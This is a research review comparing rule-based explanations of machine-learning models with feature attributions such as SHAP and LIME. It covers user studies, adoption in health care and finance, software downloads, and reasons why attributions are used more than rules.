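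Some patterns in sequences are awkward to express as ordinary rules. Suppose a lender's model reads a payment history month by month and refuses anyone who has ever missed two payments in a row. A rule would need a separate case for every pair of consecutive months, but an automaton needs only three states: no payment just missed, one just missed, and two missed in a row. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted automata from recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Their algorithm queries the network, proposes an automaton and looks for sequences that the two classify differently. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on its training or test data, but the extraction showed that it also accepted strings such as "25.net", which has no @ sign.

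Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that reproduces a model's numerical output. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of methods that combine neural networks with symbols, describes using it to turn a network's continuous features into explicit equations. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulation of dark matter and fitted equations to its internal parts. The resulting formula was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data. The formula is therefore scientifically useful but an imperfect explanation of the network, because the two behave differently on such data.

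### Does the rule describe the computation?

Sawant and Krejčí object that rules extracted from neural networks often approximate the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, without describing the computation inside the network. Their review is about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm that a network's parts carry out.

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". The rule "choose the name that appears only once" predicts this for both GPT-2 small and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, but it doesn't show how either model finds the answer. In GPT-2 small, researchers traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. Mamba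 shifts the names forward by one position and relies mainly on a single layer.

This matters little to somebody who only wants to predict the next answer, but it matters more for unfamiliar inputs, where two mechanisms that used to agree may give different answers. Transcoders, simpler networks that researchers train to imitate a layer, have the same problem. Sawant and Krejčí note that a transcoder can reproduce the layer's output through a different mechanism.

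MechaRule addresses part of the objection, because ablation shows that the outcome depends on the activation, though not that the activation detects what the rule mentions. Suppose an activation helps with every sum, and the model is least confident when the result is between 175 and 200. Ablating the activation would change mainly those answers, so MechaRule would learn a rule about that range even though the activation isn't specific to it. Ablation can also miss a mechanism that has a backup. When researchers disabled the strongest of the heads that continue repeated patterns in a text, weaker ones took over with almost no loss of accuracy.

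Sovrano and colleagues accept that their evidence concerns whether an activation is necessary and doesn't establish a sufficient or unique mechanism. The account of GPT-2 small meets the objection better because it assigns each step of the rule to particular heads and tests them by intervention. But it covers one sentence pattern in a small model, and Sawant and Krejčí see a substantial gap between such results and explanations of how the largest models reason or plan.

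## Do people understand rules better than feature attributions?

Whether people understand rules better than feature attributions depends largely on what they use the explanation for. A rule helps people predict the model's output quickly and accurately in the cases it covers. Attributions are better for identifying which features mattered. The evidence that either one improves people's own decisions is weak.

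The most direct test of understanding is forward simulation, in which people see explanations and then predict a model's output on new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues cite studies from 2007 and 2009 in which people preferred, trusted and understood rules better than the alternatives. Those studies predate LIME and SHAP, so they could not have compared rules with either method.

### Predictions with the option to abstain

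In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student used one method on income data and the other on data about repeat offending. Students first saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten new people. They made ten more predictions after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. They were to answer only when very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know".

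After seeing one anchor on the income data, the students answered in only 43.1% of cases, but every answer was right. After seeing one LIME explanation, they answered in 89.2% of cases and were right in 68.3% of those. Anchors therefore led to much higher precision, while LIME led to more correct answers in total (61% of all cases, against 43%) but also to wrong answers in 28%.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) avoid this kind of scoring because it favours explanations that apply to very few inputs. A rough correction is to assume the students would have tossed a coin for every case they skipped.

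| Data and number of explanations | Answered: LIME | Answered: anchors | Precision: LIME | Precision: anchors | Right overall with coin tosses: LIME | Right overall with coin tosses: anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 89.2% | 43.1% | 68.3% | 100% | 66.3% | 71.6% |
| Income, two | 78.5% | 62.3% | 89.9% | 87.4% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Recidivism, one | 55.4% | 24.6% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 76.6% | 61.8% |
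| Recidivism, two | 63.1% | 45.4% | 72.9% | 95.8% | 64.4% | 70.8% |

If skipped cases are scored as coin tosses, anchors and LIME each lead in two comparisons. The anchors' lead after one explanation on the income data shrinks from 32 points to 5, and a tie on the recidivism data becomes a 15-point lead for LIME. Coin tosses probably understate how well the students would have done on the skipped recidivism cases, since their confident answers on that data were right 83.1% of the time even without explanations. This lowers the anchors score more, because anchors users skipped more cases.

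The figures are also unstable. After a second explanation, precision fell from 98.1% to 72.9% with LIME on the recidivism data and from 100% to 87.4% with anchors on the income data. A second explanation could mislead people, but with about 13 students per combination, chance and the choice of examples probably explain much of these drops.

The same students predicted how a system would answer questions about two photographs, choosing from five possible answers. Their precision was 93.0% and 98.9% with anchors, against 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. On the first photograph, LIME users were less precise than students without any explanation (61.5%). LIME users again answered about twice as often as anchor users. If everyone had guessed at random on the questions they skipped, LIME users would have been slightly more accurate than anchor users on the first photograph and 9 points more accurate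 on the second.

Anchors have a clearer advantage in speed, with their users faster in all six comparisons. On the income data, they took 13.0 seconds per prediction after one explanation, compared with 28.5 seconds for LIME users. Some of this difference may come from users abstaining, since a single failed condition shows that a rule doesn't apply. Many students also said anchors were easier to apply than LIME's weights, which they had to combine.

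A rule's high precision may or may not make up for the cases it doesn't cover, depending on how harmful a mistake would be. An auditor who can query the model about uncovered cases loses little by not predicting them. An applicant who wants to know whether a different application would succeed needs an answer even if no rule covers it.

### Predictions for every case

Hase and Bansal required participants to give an answer for every input. They tested 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics on income data and film reviews. They chose test cases so that the model was wrong about half of them. Otherwise, a student who knew what kinds of people earn high salaries could have predicted an accurate model's output without understanding the model.

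In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 predictions and then predicted the model's output for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 predictions with explanations and repeated the test on the same new inputs. In the counterfactual simulation test, students saw an input with its prediction and had to predict the output for an altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

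Across both tests, accuracy on the income data started at about 71%. It rose by 11.3 percentage points with LIME and by 5.0 with anchors, and only the gain with LIME was statistically significant. On film reviews, the gains were 1.0 points with LIME and 1.7 with anchors, and neither was significant.

Hase and Bansal's experiment is weak evidence that LIME beats anchors. The 95% confidence interval for the gain on income data runs from about 2 to 20 points for LIME and from −4 to 14 for anchors. The gap between the two gains is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 12. The experiment also tested five methods on two kinds of data. If none of the methods helped, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one of ten independent tests would give a result as strong as LIME's. The experiment does suggest that the large advantage of anchors in 2018 came partly from letting people abstain.

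The set-up may also have put anchors at a disadvantage. Students couldn't look back at the explanations while predicting, and some found them difficult to remember. In the 2018 test with simulated users, the average anchor for a similar network on the income data applied to less than 8% of people, so even a student who remembered all 16 rules could have faced many inputs that none of them covered. Hase and Bansal did not use the 2018 method that selects anchors to cover as many inputs as possible, and they acknowledge that both anchors and LIME might do better with such a method.

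One of their film reviews shows a limit that more coverage wouldn't remove. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The anchor no longer applied, so it didn't help the students predict the new rating, which was negative. LIME gave five words with tiny weights, which didn't help either. Only 7 of 13 answers were right across all the methods.

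Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, suggest that people find rules easy because an if-then rule invites a familiar inference: if A then B, A is true, so B. This fits the speed and precision of the students in 2018. But the inference works only when A is true, and in the altered film review A was false.

UnCLE's test with 18 students, described earlier, also favoured rules, but its precision figures covered only the cases in which students answered "yes". They don't measure how well the students did on the rest.

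### Naming the important features

Attributions have a large advantage when people have to say what mattered in a decision. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) showed 438 people, mostly non-experts, how a model decided on loans. Each person saw the same seven scenarios in one of six displays. The model used five features, including sex, and favoured men. In one scenario, two applicants who differed only in sex received different decisions.

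| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

ELI5 lists each feature's contribution in a coloured table. Ceteris-paribus profiles plot how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same.

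The comprehension score combines three kinds of question: whether the model would approve this applicant, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. Of LIME's 41.2 points, 33.5 came from the two questions about features. An attribution chart shows those answers directly, whereas an anchor doesn't rank its conditions and leaves out all other features. The two results are compatible because the students in the 2018 study did well with anchors on new cases, and none of the comprehension questions was about a new applicant.

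The low score for ceteris-paribus profiles suggests that the rule format was not the whole problem. Those profiles show a lot about each feature, but readers have to work out how important the feature is from the shape of the curves. Kaufman and colleagues found an average score of 39.0 for displays that stated the size and direction of each effect and 23.5 for those that left readers to infer them.

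Another reason anchors may be a poor way to spot bias is that the refused applicant's anchor can omit sex if the other conditions already reach the precision threshold, even though the approved applicant meets those conditions too. Comparing the two applicants directly makes the difference obvious.

### Trust in a biased model

People who understood the biased model better tended to trust it less, though the correlation was weak (−0.28). Kaufman and colleagues traced it to perceived bias. People with higher comprehension scores noticed more bias, and people who noticed more bias trusted the model less. Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect of its own on trust.

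Lower trust was the right response here, so the somewhat higher trust among people who saw anchors doesn't count in favour of rules. In follow-up experiments, making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the display so that people noticed less bias also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, although the model was equally biased. A lender who chose explanations by how much applicants trusted the model could therefore choose ones that hide the model's faults.

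### Making better decisions

Predicting a model's output is different from making good decisions with its help. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests. One group had no help from AI. A second saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups also saw one type of explanation each: similar applicants, a SHAP chart, an Anchors rule or counterfactuals.

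Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but it had no significant advantage. Its p-value was 0.035, above the stricter threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals came closest to that threshold, at 0.015. Cau and Spano report no sign that the rules raised accuracy, even at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The model was wrong about three of the eight requests, so anyone who copied it every time would have been right 62.5% of the time. People who saw its predictions were right only about 52% of the time. They rejected many correct predictions that came with low confidence and followed the wrong predictions 77% of the time.

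It isn't surprising that rules failed to help people catch the model's mistakes. Participants saw each rule's precision, which measures how often the model makes the same prediction when the rule applies, not how likely an applicant is to repay. A reader who takes 95% precision to mean that a loan refusal is 95% likely to be right will trust the model too much.

Dorsch and Moll review a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people predicted incomes with a model's help. Here too, neither a chart of feature attributions nor the model's stated confidence significantly improved people's accuracy. The same cases were hard for both people and the model, so the model's help added little. In a 2022 experiment by Le and colleagues, counterfactuals did raise accuracy compared with no explanation. The evidence that explanations improve decisions is therefore somewhat stronger for counterfactuals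 than for rules or attributions.

### Preferences

Preferences differ between groups. Of the 26 students in the 2018 study, 21 preferred anchors. Participants in Hase and Bansal's experiment rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, from 1 to 7. They rated LIME slightly higher than anchors on income data (5.4 against 5.0) and clearly higher on film reviews (4.8 against 3.9).

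Clinicians also leaned towards attributions. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands and showed them a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of weighted rules for a toy example. The clinicians generally found the chart intuitive and quick to read, although two said they already knew this kind of explanation. Others distrusted its simplicity, and one called it almost "not believable" for a complex decision. They saw rules as closer to medical reasoning and as something concrete to base a decision on.

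Eleven interviews are too few to show what clinicians in general prefer, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to take part. The result is still worth noting because Röber and colleagues used their own rule method, so any bias on their part would more likely have favoured rules. But their rules differ from anchors because the reader has to combine several weighted rules, as with RuleFit, which is close to the mental arithmetic that the students disliked in LIME.

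Liking an explanation is poor evidence of understanding it. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people who rated an explanation highly predicted the model's behavior better, although their data don't rule out a modest link. In the loan display study, people's perceived understanding of the model had a correlation of only 0.33 with their performance. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts, yet counterfactuals came closest to improving their decisions. Twelve participants called rules useful and easy to understand, and 12 complained that rules were hard to understand or lacked reasoning.

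### Experts and their own concepts

Domain experts may reject both kinds of explanation if the features mean little to them. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) interviewed 39 people about a model that separated edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones (*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*). The group included 13 mushroom experts, 8 students familiar with data analysis and 18 students from the social sciences and humanities (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms*). Participants thought aloud while looking at slides showing SHAP, LIME, anchor and counterfactual explanations.

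The students used the explanations to learn about the model, but mostly found them insufficient. The experts compared the explanations with what they knew about fungi. All of the experts said that toxicity depends on the species, while the model worked from features such as cap diameter and stalk height. Some experts ignored a slide and talked about mushroom biology instead, either because they couldn't read the chart or thought its data useless for identifying a species.

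One slide showed an anchor under which the model would predict "edible" with 97.2% certainty. That leaves about one exception in 36 covered mushrooms, a high rate for someone who plans to eat them. The interviews suggest that a condition has to be readable and that an expert also has to accept it as relevant. They were qualitative and don't show which method people understood best.

### Long rules and large rule sets

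The number of rules can matter as much as their form. Two of the ten clinicians who discussed the explanations with Röber and colleagues said many rules might be too complicated to use on the spot. The clinicians saw more use for them in research, where there is time to study how patient characteristics relate to outcomes.

Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, added attributions to rules because they thought doctors and patients might not fully understand the rules. Their model uses 301 rules to predict the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer, and several rules can apply to one patient. They grouped the model's inputs into factors, such as smoking or the type of radiotherapy, and scored each factor by how widely it appears in the rules that apply to the patient.

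In their user study, people compared the raw rules with a radar chart and a list of these factors. The results suggested that the chart and list were more interpretable and useful than the raw rules. The study measured people's impressions, not whether they could predict the model's output. The scores also lose information that the rules contain. A factor that appears in every applicable rule gets the highest score even if changing it would barely affect the predicted risk, and the score doesn't show whether the factor raises or lowers that risk.

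There is less evidence about the length of a single rule. In the 2018 experiment, anchors had one to five conditions and LIME explanations had at most five terms, so its results don't apply to the nine-condition anchors that can occur near a decision boundary. One of Cau and Spano's participants complained that some rules contained more information than others, which made the choice harder. But the anchor "bittersweet" had only one condition, and it didn't help anyone predict the altered review. A longer rule may be more useful if its extra conditions add information about the case at hand.

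How rules are arranged probably matters too. Ribeiro and colleagues, citing Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, say that short rules that don't overlap are easier to interpret than decision lists or trees.

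## How much less are rules used than feature attributions?

Feature attributions appear about six times as often as rules in published studies in health care, the field with the most detailed count. Attributions are also well ahead in reviews of applied papers, a survey of financial firms and software downloads. But these sources measure different things, and none gives a reliable ratio for systems in daily use.

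### What people see in user studies

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies in which people, mostly with medical training, evaluated explanations of an AI system. They searched five databases in May 2024 and excluded studies in which a person had made up the predictions or written the explanations. They recorded the form of each explanation separately from the method that produced it. This avoids the problem with the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which puts LIME under the same heading as rule extraction.

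| Form of explanation | Studies that showed it | Studies that showed only this form |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 58 | 36 |
| Data-centric | 20 | 9 |
| Example-based | 14 | 3 |
| Rules | 10 | 4 |
| Counterfactuals | 8 | 2 |

Data-centric explanations describe the input data to give the reader context. Feature importance covers attributions such as SHAP and heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the model's output.

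Feature importance appeared in 5.8 times as many studies as rules did, and in 9 times as many among studies that showed only one form of explanation. Only ten of the 82 studies showed rules, so these ratios are imprecise. If the 82 studies were a random sample from a larger literature, the overall ratio there could be anywhere from about 3 to 11.

Of the 35 studies with tabular data, 29 showed feature importance and 5 showed rules, based on matching the review's lists of studies against each other. This is the same 5.8 to 1 ratio as overall, so the 27 studies that used images, which rules suit badly, don't explain the gap.

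The ratio of feature importance to rules varies more between medical fields than between data types. In emergency medicine, 11 studies showed feature importance and none showed rules, while in cardiology three studies showed feature importance and three showed rules. With so few cardiology studies, this difference may be due to chance, but the overall ratio may not hold in every field.

Counting methods instead of forms makes the gap look wider. SHAP was the most common method, used in 17 studies according to the review's text and 23 according to its table of methods. Only two studies used rule extraction, but ten showed rules, so most of those ten got their rules another way. Four used models that are interpretable by design, and one used a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, to look for new uses for existing drugs.

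Ten studies out of 82 is the better measure of how often people see rules, while two out of 82 measures how often researchers extract rules from a finished model and then test them on users. The second number is strikingly low, given that El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 89 papers proposing ways to extract rules from neural networks alone.

### Papers about applications

Most applied papers don't test their explanations on people, so user studies are a small and perhaps unusual part of the literature. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) covers 512 journal articles published between January 2021 and February 2024. It excludes papers that only introduce a new method, so it measures how methods are used.

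Feature importance was again the most common form of explanation, and SHAP and LIME were the most common methods. The review lists rules among the "other commonly used forms", along with counterfactuals and saliency maps (a kind of heatmap). It describes Anchors as much less popular than SHAP and LIME.

Its percentages give a rough minimum for the number of papers that used rules. About 12% of the 512 papers relied on intrinsically explainable models, 41% of those models were tree-based, and 38% of the tree-based ones used rules as the explanation, which gives about 10 papers. The count rises to about 17 if the same shares hold for the 9% of papers that combined such models with post-hoc methods. The true total must be higher, because rules can also come from Anchors, surrogates and models that aren't trees.

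Even for intrinsically explainable trees, feature importance was a more common form of explanation (50%) than rules (38%). The trees already contained rules, but researchers often presented a ranking of features instead, or as well.

SHAP has a larger share in a more recent review, *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026), which covers 36 studies published from 2020 to 2025. About 21 of the studies used SHAP, about 12 used Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps for image networks, and about 11 used LIME. The review lists Anchors among the other methods without giving a number.

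SHAP's share is 58% here, compared with 21% to 28% in the user studies. SHAP's growth may explain part of the difference, but Aravindkumar and colleagues' search method probably contributed too. One of their queries for imaging studies named SHAP and Grad-CAM but no rule-based method. On Google Scholar, which ranks results by relevance, they screened only the first 20 results for each query. Both choices make papers that use well-known methods more likely to be included.

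These three reviews are also not fully independent, because two cover only health care and health is by far the largest field in the third. They are good evidence that medical researchers prefer attributions, but much weaker evidence about other fields, such as manufacturing or insurance.

### Rules that count as models

*Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* acknowledges that many papers use decision trees or logistic regression without listing them as explanation methods. Its search required "explainable artificial intelligence" or "XAI" in the title, abstract or keywords, so it could not include a paper that printed its decision tree in full but used neither term there.

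The health-care user studies allow a rough check on how much this matters. Of the 82 studies, 20 used a tree-based or rule-based model, and only five of those 20 appear in the review's list of studies that showed rules. Counting the other 15 as rule-based explanations would raise the total from 10 to 25, still less than half of the 58 studies with feature importance. Even 25 is far too high, since most of the tree-based models were random forests or boosted trees, which are too large to read.

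So the classification of models can't account for the gap within this sample. It may matter more outside the sample, which includes only studies that evaluated an explanation. For example, doctors who estimate stroke risk with CHADS2, the score compared earlier with Bayesian rule lists, use a model simple enough to apply by hand, but that routine use wouldn't count as an explanation in any of these reviews.

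### Financial firms

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, is the closest thing to a count of deployed systems. It received answers from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, and three-quarters of the firms were using AI.

Of the firms that used AI, 81% used some explainability method. Feature importance was the most popular at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. The survey defines feature importance as a general ranking of a model's features, so the SHAP figure more closely matches feature attribution.

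Feature importance and SHAP were the two most popular approaches, so rules must have come below 64%, but their share could be far lower. Firms also combine methods. If all three percentages refer to firms that use AI, at least 55% used both feature importance and SHAP (72 + 64 − 81), and the Bank of England reports that over half of firms used three or more methods. A bank counted in the SHAP figure may therefore also explain some of its decisions with rules.

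The survey also counts each firm once, however widely it uses a method. The median large UK bank had 39 uses of AI, and a bank that applied SHAP to one of them would count the same as a bank that applied it to all 39.

The figures on model types refer to individual uses of AI, so they better show how many readable models are in operation. Boosted trees made up 32% of all uses, and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, made up 10%. Random forests and decision trees came next, so single decision trees made up at most about a tenth. Even if every one of those trees served as its own explanation, at least three times as many boosted models would need a separate one.

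### Software downloads

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports 193 million downloads of the Python package shap by February 2024, about 129 times the 1.5 million for dice-ml, a package that generates counterfactuals.

| Date | Downloads of shap in total | In the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 193 million | – |
| May 2025 | 301 million | 7.5 million |
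| May 2026 | – | 12.3 million |

The figures for 2025 come from ClickHouse's *shap* page, and those for 2026 come from the *shap* page on pypilb.vercel.app, a third-party leaderboard. The first two totals imply an average of about 7.5 million downloads a month between them, which matches the monthly figure for May 2025, so the trackers seem consistent. Monthly downloads in May 2026 were about 64% higher than a year earlier. This shows rising demand for the package, but without comparable figures for rule-based packages, it doesn't show that the gap is widening.

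These numbers count file transfers, not people. According to the official guide *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, the public dataset has one entry for every download from PyPI, the main repository of Python packages. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap* says that its counts may include mirrors, which are copies of the repository, and automated builds, which often reinstall a program's packages each time they test it. A single project that reinstalls shap 40 times a day would produce 1,200 downloads in a month, the same number as 1,200 people installing it once each.

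Automated installs probably inflate shap's download count by a larger factor than the other package's, which would distort the ratio between them, because other software depends on shap. For example, powershap uses SHAP values to choose a model's features. pepy.tech's *powershap* page shows more than 2.5 million downloads, including automated builds. People who use powershap need SHAP values but may never explain a prediction to anyone.

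The gap between SHAP and counterfactual methods is much smaller in user studies than in downloads. In the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 17 studies used SHAP and five used a counterfactual method, a ratio of 3.4 to 1, compared with 129 to 1 for downloads of SHAP and dice-ml. Software developers may favour SHAP much more than medical researchers do. But the download ratio also omits counterfactuals produced without dice-ml, and DiCE, the method behind that package, appeared three years after SHAP, so the package has had less time to accumulate downloads.

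The comparison with dice-ml is only indirect evidence about rules, and a direct comparison would have its own problems. State and colleagues took the LORE code for their study from GitHub, so their use of it would not appear in PyPI's figures. Alibi offers other kinds of explanation besides Anchors, and its downloads don't show which one the user wanted. The use of decision trees is even harder to trace, because they come with scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library that people install for many other reasons.

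## Why do rules receive less attention?

Rules probably receive less attention than feature attributions mainly because SHAP can quickly explain every prediction of a tree ensemble, and because it was built into software that people already used. Both advantages are well documented, but their effect on people's choices is only plausible, because no study appears to have asked practitioners why they preferred attributions to rules. These reasons can still be tested indirectly, since each implies that the gap in attention should be wider in some settings than in others.

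### Speed

SHAP values used to be hard to compute for tree ensembles because the formula uses the expected prediction for every subset of known features. With 100 features there are about $10^{30}$ subsets, far too many to try one by one. For a single subset, a program can find the expected prediction by walking down each tree. It follows the applicant's branch when the tree tests a known feature, and otherwise follows both branches, weighting them by the share of training cases in each.

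TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, handles all the feature subsets in a single pass down each tree. It tracks the share of subsets of each size that would reach each branch, then uses these shares at every leaf to credit the features on the path. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves, $M$ features and depth $D$, this reduces the number of steps from the order of $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$. With 1,000 trees of depth 10, that is roughly 100 million steps, and explaining one prediction took 0.08 seconds.

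The result, which people often call exact, is exact only for this way of handling unknown features. Take a single tree that tests income first and refuses applicants who have both a low income and a missed payment. As in the earlier example, 40% of applicants have a low income, 20% have missed a payment and 15% have both problems. If only the missed payment is known, TreeSHAP follows both income branches and calculates a 40% chance of refusal. The true chance is 75%, because three-quarters of the applicants who missed a payment also have a low income. For an applicant with both problems, TreeSHAP assigns 0.41 to income and 0.44 to the missed payment. Using the true conditional rates would give 0.24 and 0.61.

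Anchors took seconds to minutes per explanation in its original paper, and later tests also found it slow. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives approximate times for boosted trees on income and credit data. *ExMo* (2022) timed the methods on fraud data, and *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) timed SHAP and LIME in a study of their use in business research.

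| Seconds per explanation | SHAP | LIME | Anchors | Another rule method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income data | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 50 (LORE) |
| German credit data | 0.002 | 0.03 | 2 | 4 (LORE) |
| Fraud data | 5.21 | 3.25 | 67.25 | 0.42 (Bayesian rule list) |
| Business research | 30 to 90 | 0.1 | – | – |

A lender explaining one refusal can wait five seconds, but an analyst charting explanations for 10,000 applicants needs about 13 minutes at TreeSHAP's 0.08 seconds each, 14 hours at 5 seconds and almost eight days at 67 seconds. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) likewise says that methods that only query the model are often practical for single predictions but quickly become impractical for whole datasets. TreeSHAP also remains usable on unusually large models. In the *QuadraSHAP* (2026) benchmark, it took between 0.03 and 1.7 seconds per prediction on ensembles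 with 24,000 to 181,000 leaves.

Speed can't fully explain why rules receive less attention. If it decided which method people used, LIME would be more popular than SHAP wherever TreeSHAP doesn't apply. SHAP was at least 300 times slower than LIME in the business study, where computing all the SHAP explanations took 27.6 days. Rules can also be fast. A method in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) explained predictions of large tree ensembles in under a second, while Anchors sometimes needed tens of seconds. That method is too recent to show whether speed would make rules popular. Bayesian rule lists date from 2015 and are faster still, but a lender has to use the list as its model.

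### Software and old habits

People were already used to ranking features before SHAP. Lundberg and colleagues note that packages such as XGBoost and scikit-learn let users measure each feature's importance, and that one common measure dates from 1984. SHAP produced the same kind of output with a better justification. Its developers had the code merged into XGBoost and LightGBM, two of the main programs for boosted trees, and added summary plots that show SHAP values for an entire dataset.

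Software for rules was also available, but people had to look for it, and using it takes more decisions. The code for Anchors came out in February 2018, the same month as the TreeSHAP paper, and Alibi later implemented the method for tables, text and images. Anchors needs binning and extensive sampling, which the Alan Turing Institute lists as limitations, while XGBoost users can get SHAP values without either.

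The most obvious rule for explaining a decision tree's prediction is the path that the input follows through the tree. This is less useful for ensembles, because a model with 1,000 trees gives 1,000 paths for each input. Lundberg and colleagues dismissed such paths as unhelpful in 2019. Finding a useful rule for an ensemble therefore requires a further search, whereas its SHAP values can be calculated by adding those of the separate trees.

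This account fits the order of events well but is hard to test. The same people made SHAP fast, gave it plots and put it into the main libraries within about a year, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate.

### Axioms

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof gave analysts a reason to choose SHAP over other attribution methods. One of SHAP's properties, consistency, corrects a fault in an older method for trees. Suppose a tree gives a risk of 80 to patients with a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. A quarter of patients have both, so the average risk is 20. A second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, which makes the cough more important.

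The older method follows the patient's path through the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected risk when the tree tests it. The first tree tests fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40 after the fever test and to 80 after the cough test, so the cough gets 40 points. The second tree tests the cough first, and the expected risk rises from 25 to 50 and then to 90. The cough gets only 25 points, although it affects the risk more in this tree. SHAP averages over both orders, so the cough's credit rises from 30 in the first tree to 35 in the second. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60 points for the first tree, an even split was the most common answer.

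SHAP's axioms are a poor explanation of why people choose attributions over rules, though they may well explain why people choose SHAP over LIME. LIME with its usual settings lacks SHAP's guarantees, yet it is the second most common method in applied papers. Rules can also come with strong guarantees, as sufficient reasons do.

Axioms may matter more to researchers because they provide things to prove. In the survey by Sarpong and Commey, 26 of the 105 works characterise attribution methods by axioms, but they chose works for their role in a mathematical comparison, so this share is weak evidence about the field. Some of the results are also unfavourable to attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey describe a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They also cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank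 correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. These results, and the proofs that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features first, weaken the claim that theory settles the choice of explanation method.

### A number for every input

Attributions may be more convenient than local rules for describing a whole model. An attribution method such as SHAP returns a number for every feature of every input, so a user can average the values over all applicants and rank the features. A local rule leaves out most features and may apply to few people. For one network, the average anchor, a type of local rule, covered about one person in ninety. To describe the whole model with such rules, the user has to choose a few or merge them.

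Low coverage matters less when explaining a single decision, because the rule always covers the applicant it was made for. An attribution also describes only one applicant. The impression that attributions have no gaps is therefore partly wrong, but it could still make them popular.

In applied papers that relied on readable decision trees, researchers presented feature importance more often than rules. Low coverage and missing software do not explain this, because a tree's rules cover every input and scikit-learn can print them with one command. Researchers' habit of thinking about models in terms of important features seems to be a more likely reason.

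### Images and text

Attributions are easier to apply to images and text than rules are. A heatmap can mark pixels without naming them, while a readable rule needs a named condition. *Benchmarking and Survey* lists 21 explanation methods for images and places none of them in a category for rules. The list includes SHAP and LIME, which also work on tables and text, so a researcher can learn one method and use it for all three.

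If rules receive less attention than attributions because they are hard to state for images, the gap should be much smaller on tabular data, where rules are easy to state. In the health-care user studies, however, the ratio of attributions to rules was the same for tables as for all data. The difficulty with images therefore can't directly explain the gap on tables. It could contribute indirectly if people who learn SHAP for images keep using it for tables, but nobody seems to have measured this.

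Rules have also been used in these fields. The list of image methods omits Anchors, although Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to photographs in their 2018 paper. They also used it to explain how a translation system chose between Portuguese words for "this". They found that the words "This", "is" and "question" together were enough for the system to choose "Esta", the form that matches the feminine noun "questão". A rule can state this combination of words directly.

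### Ready-made evaluations

Researchers need numbers to show that a new method is better than the old ones. Quantus and OpenXAI, two open-source toolkits for evaluating explanations, mainly score attributions, so researchers can evaluate a new attribution method with little extra work but may have to write their own tests for a new rule method.

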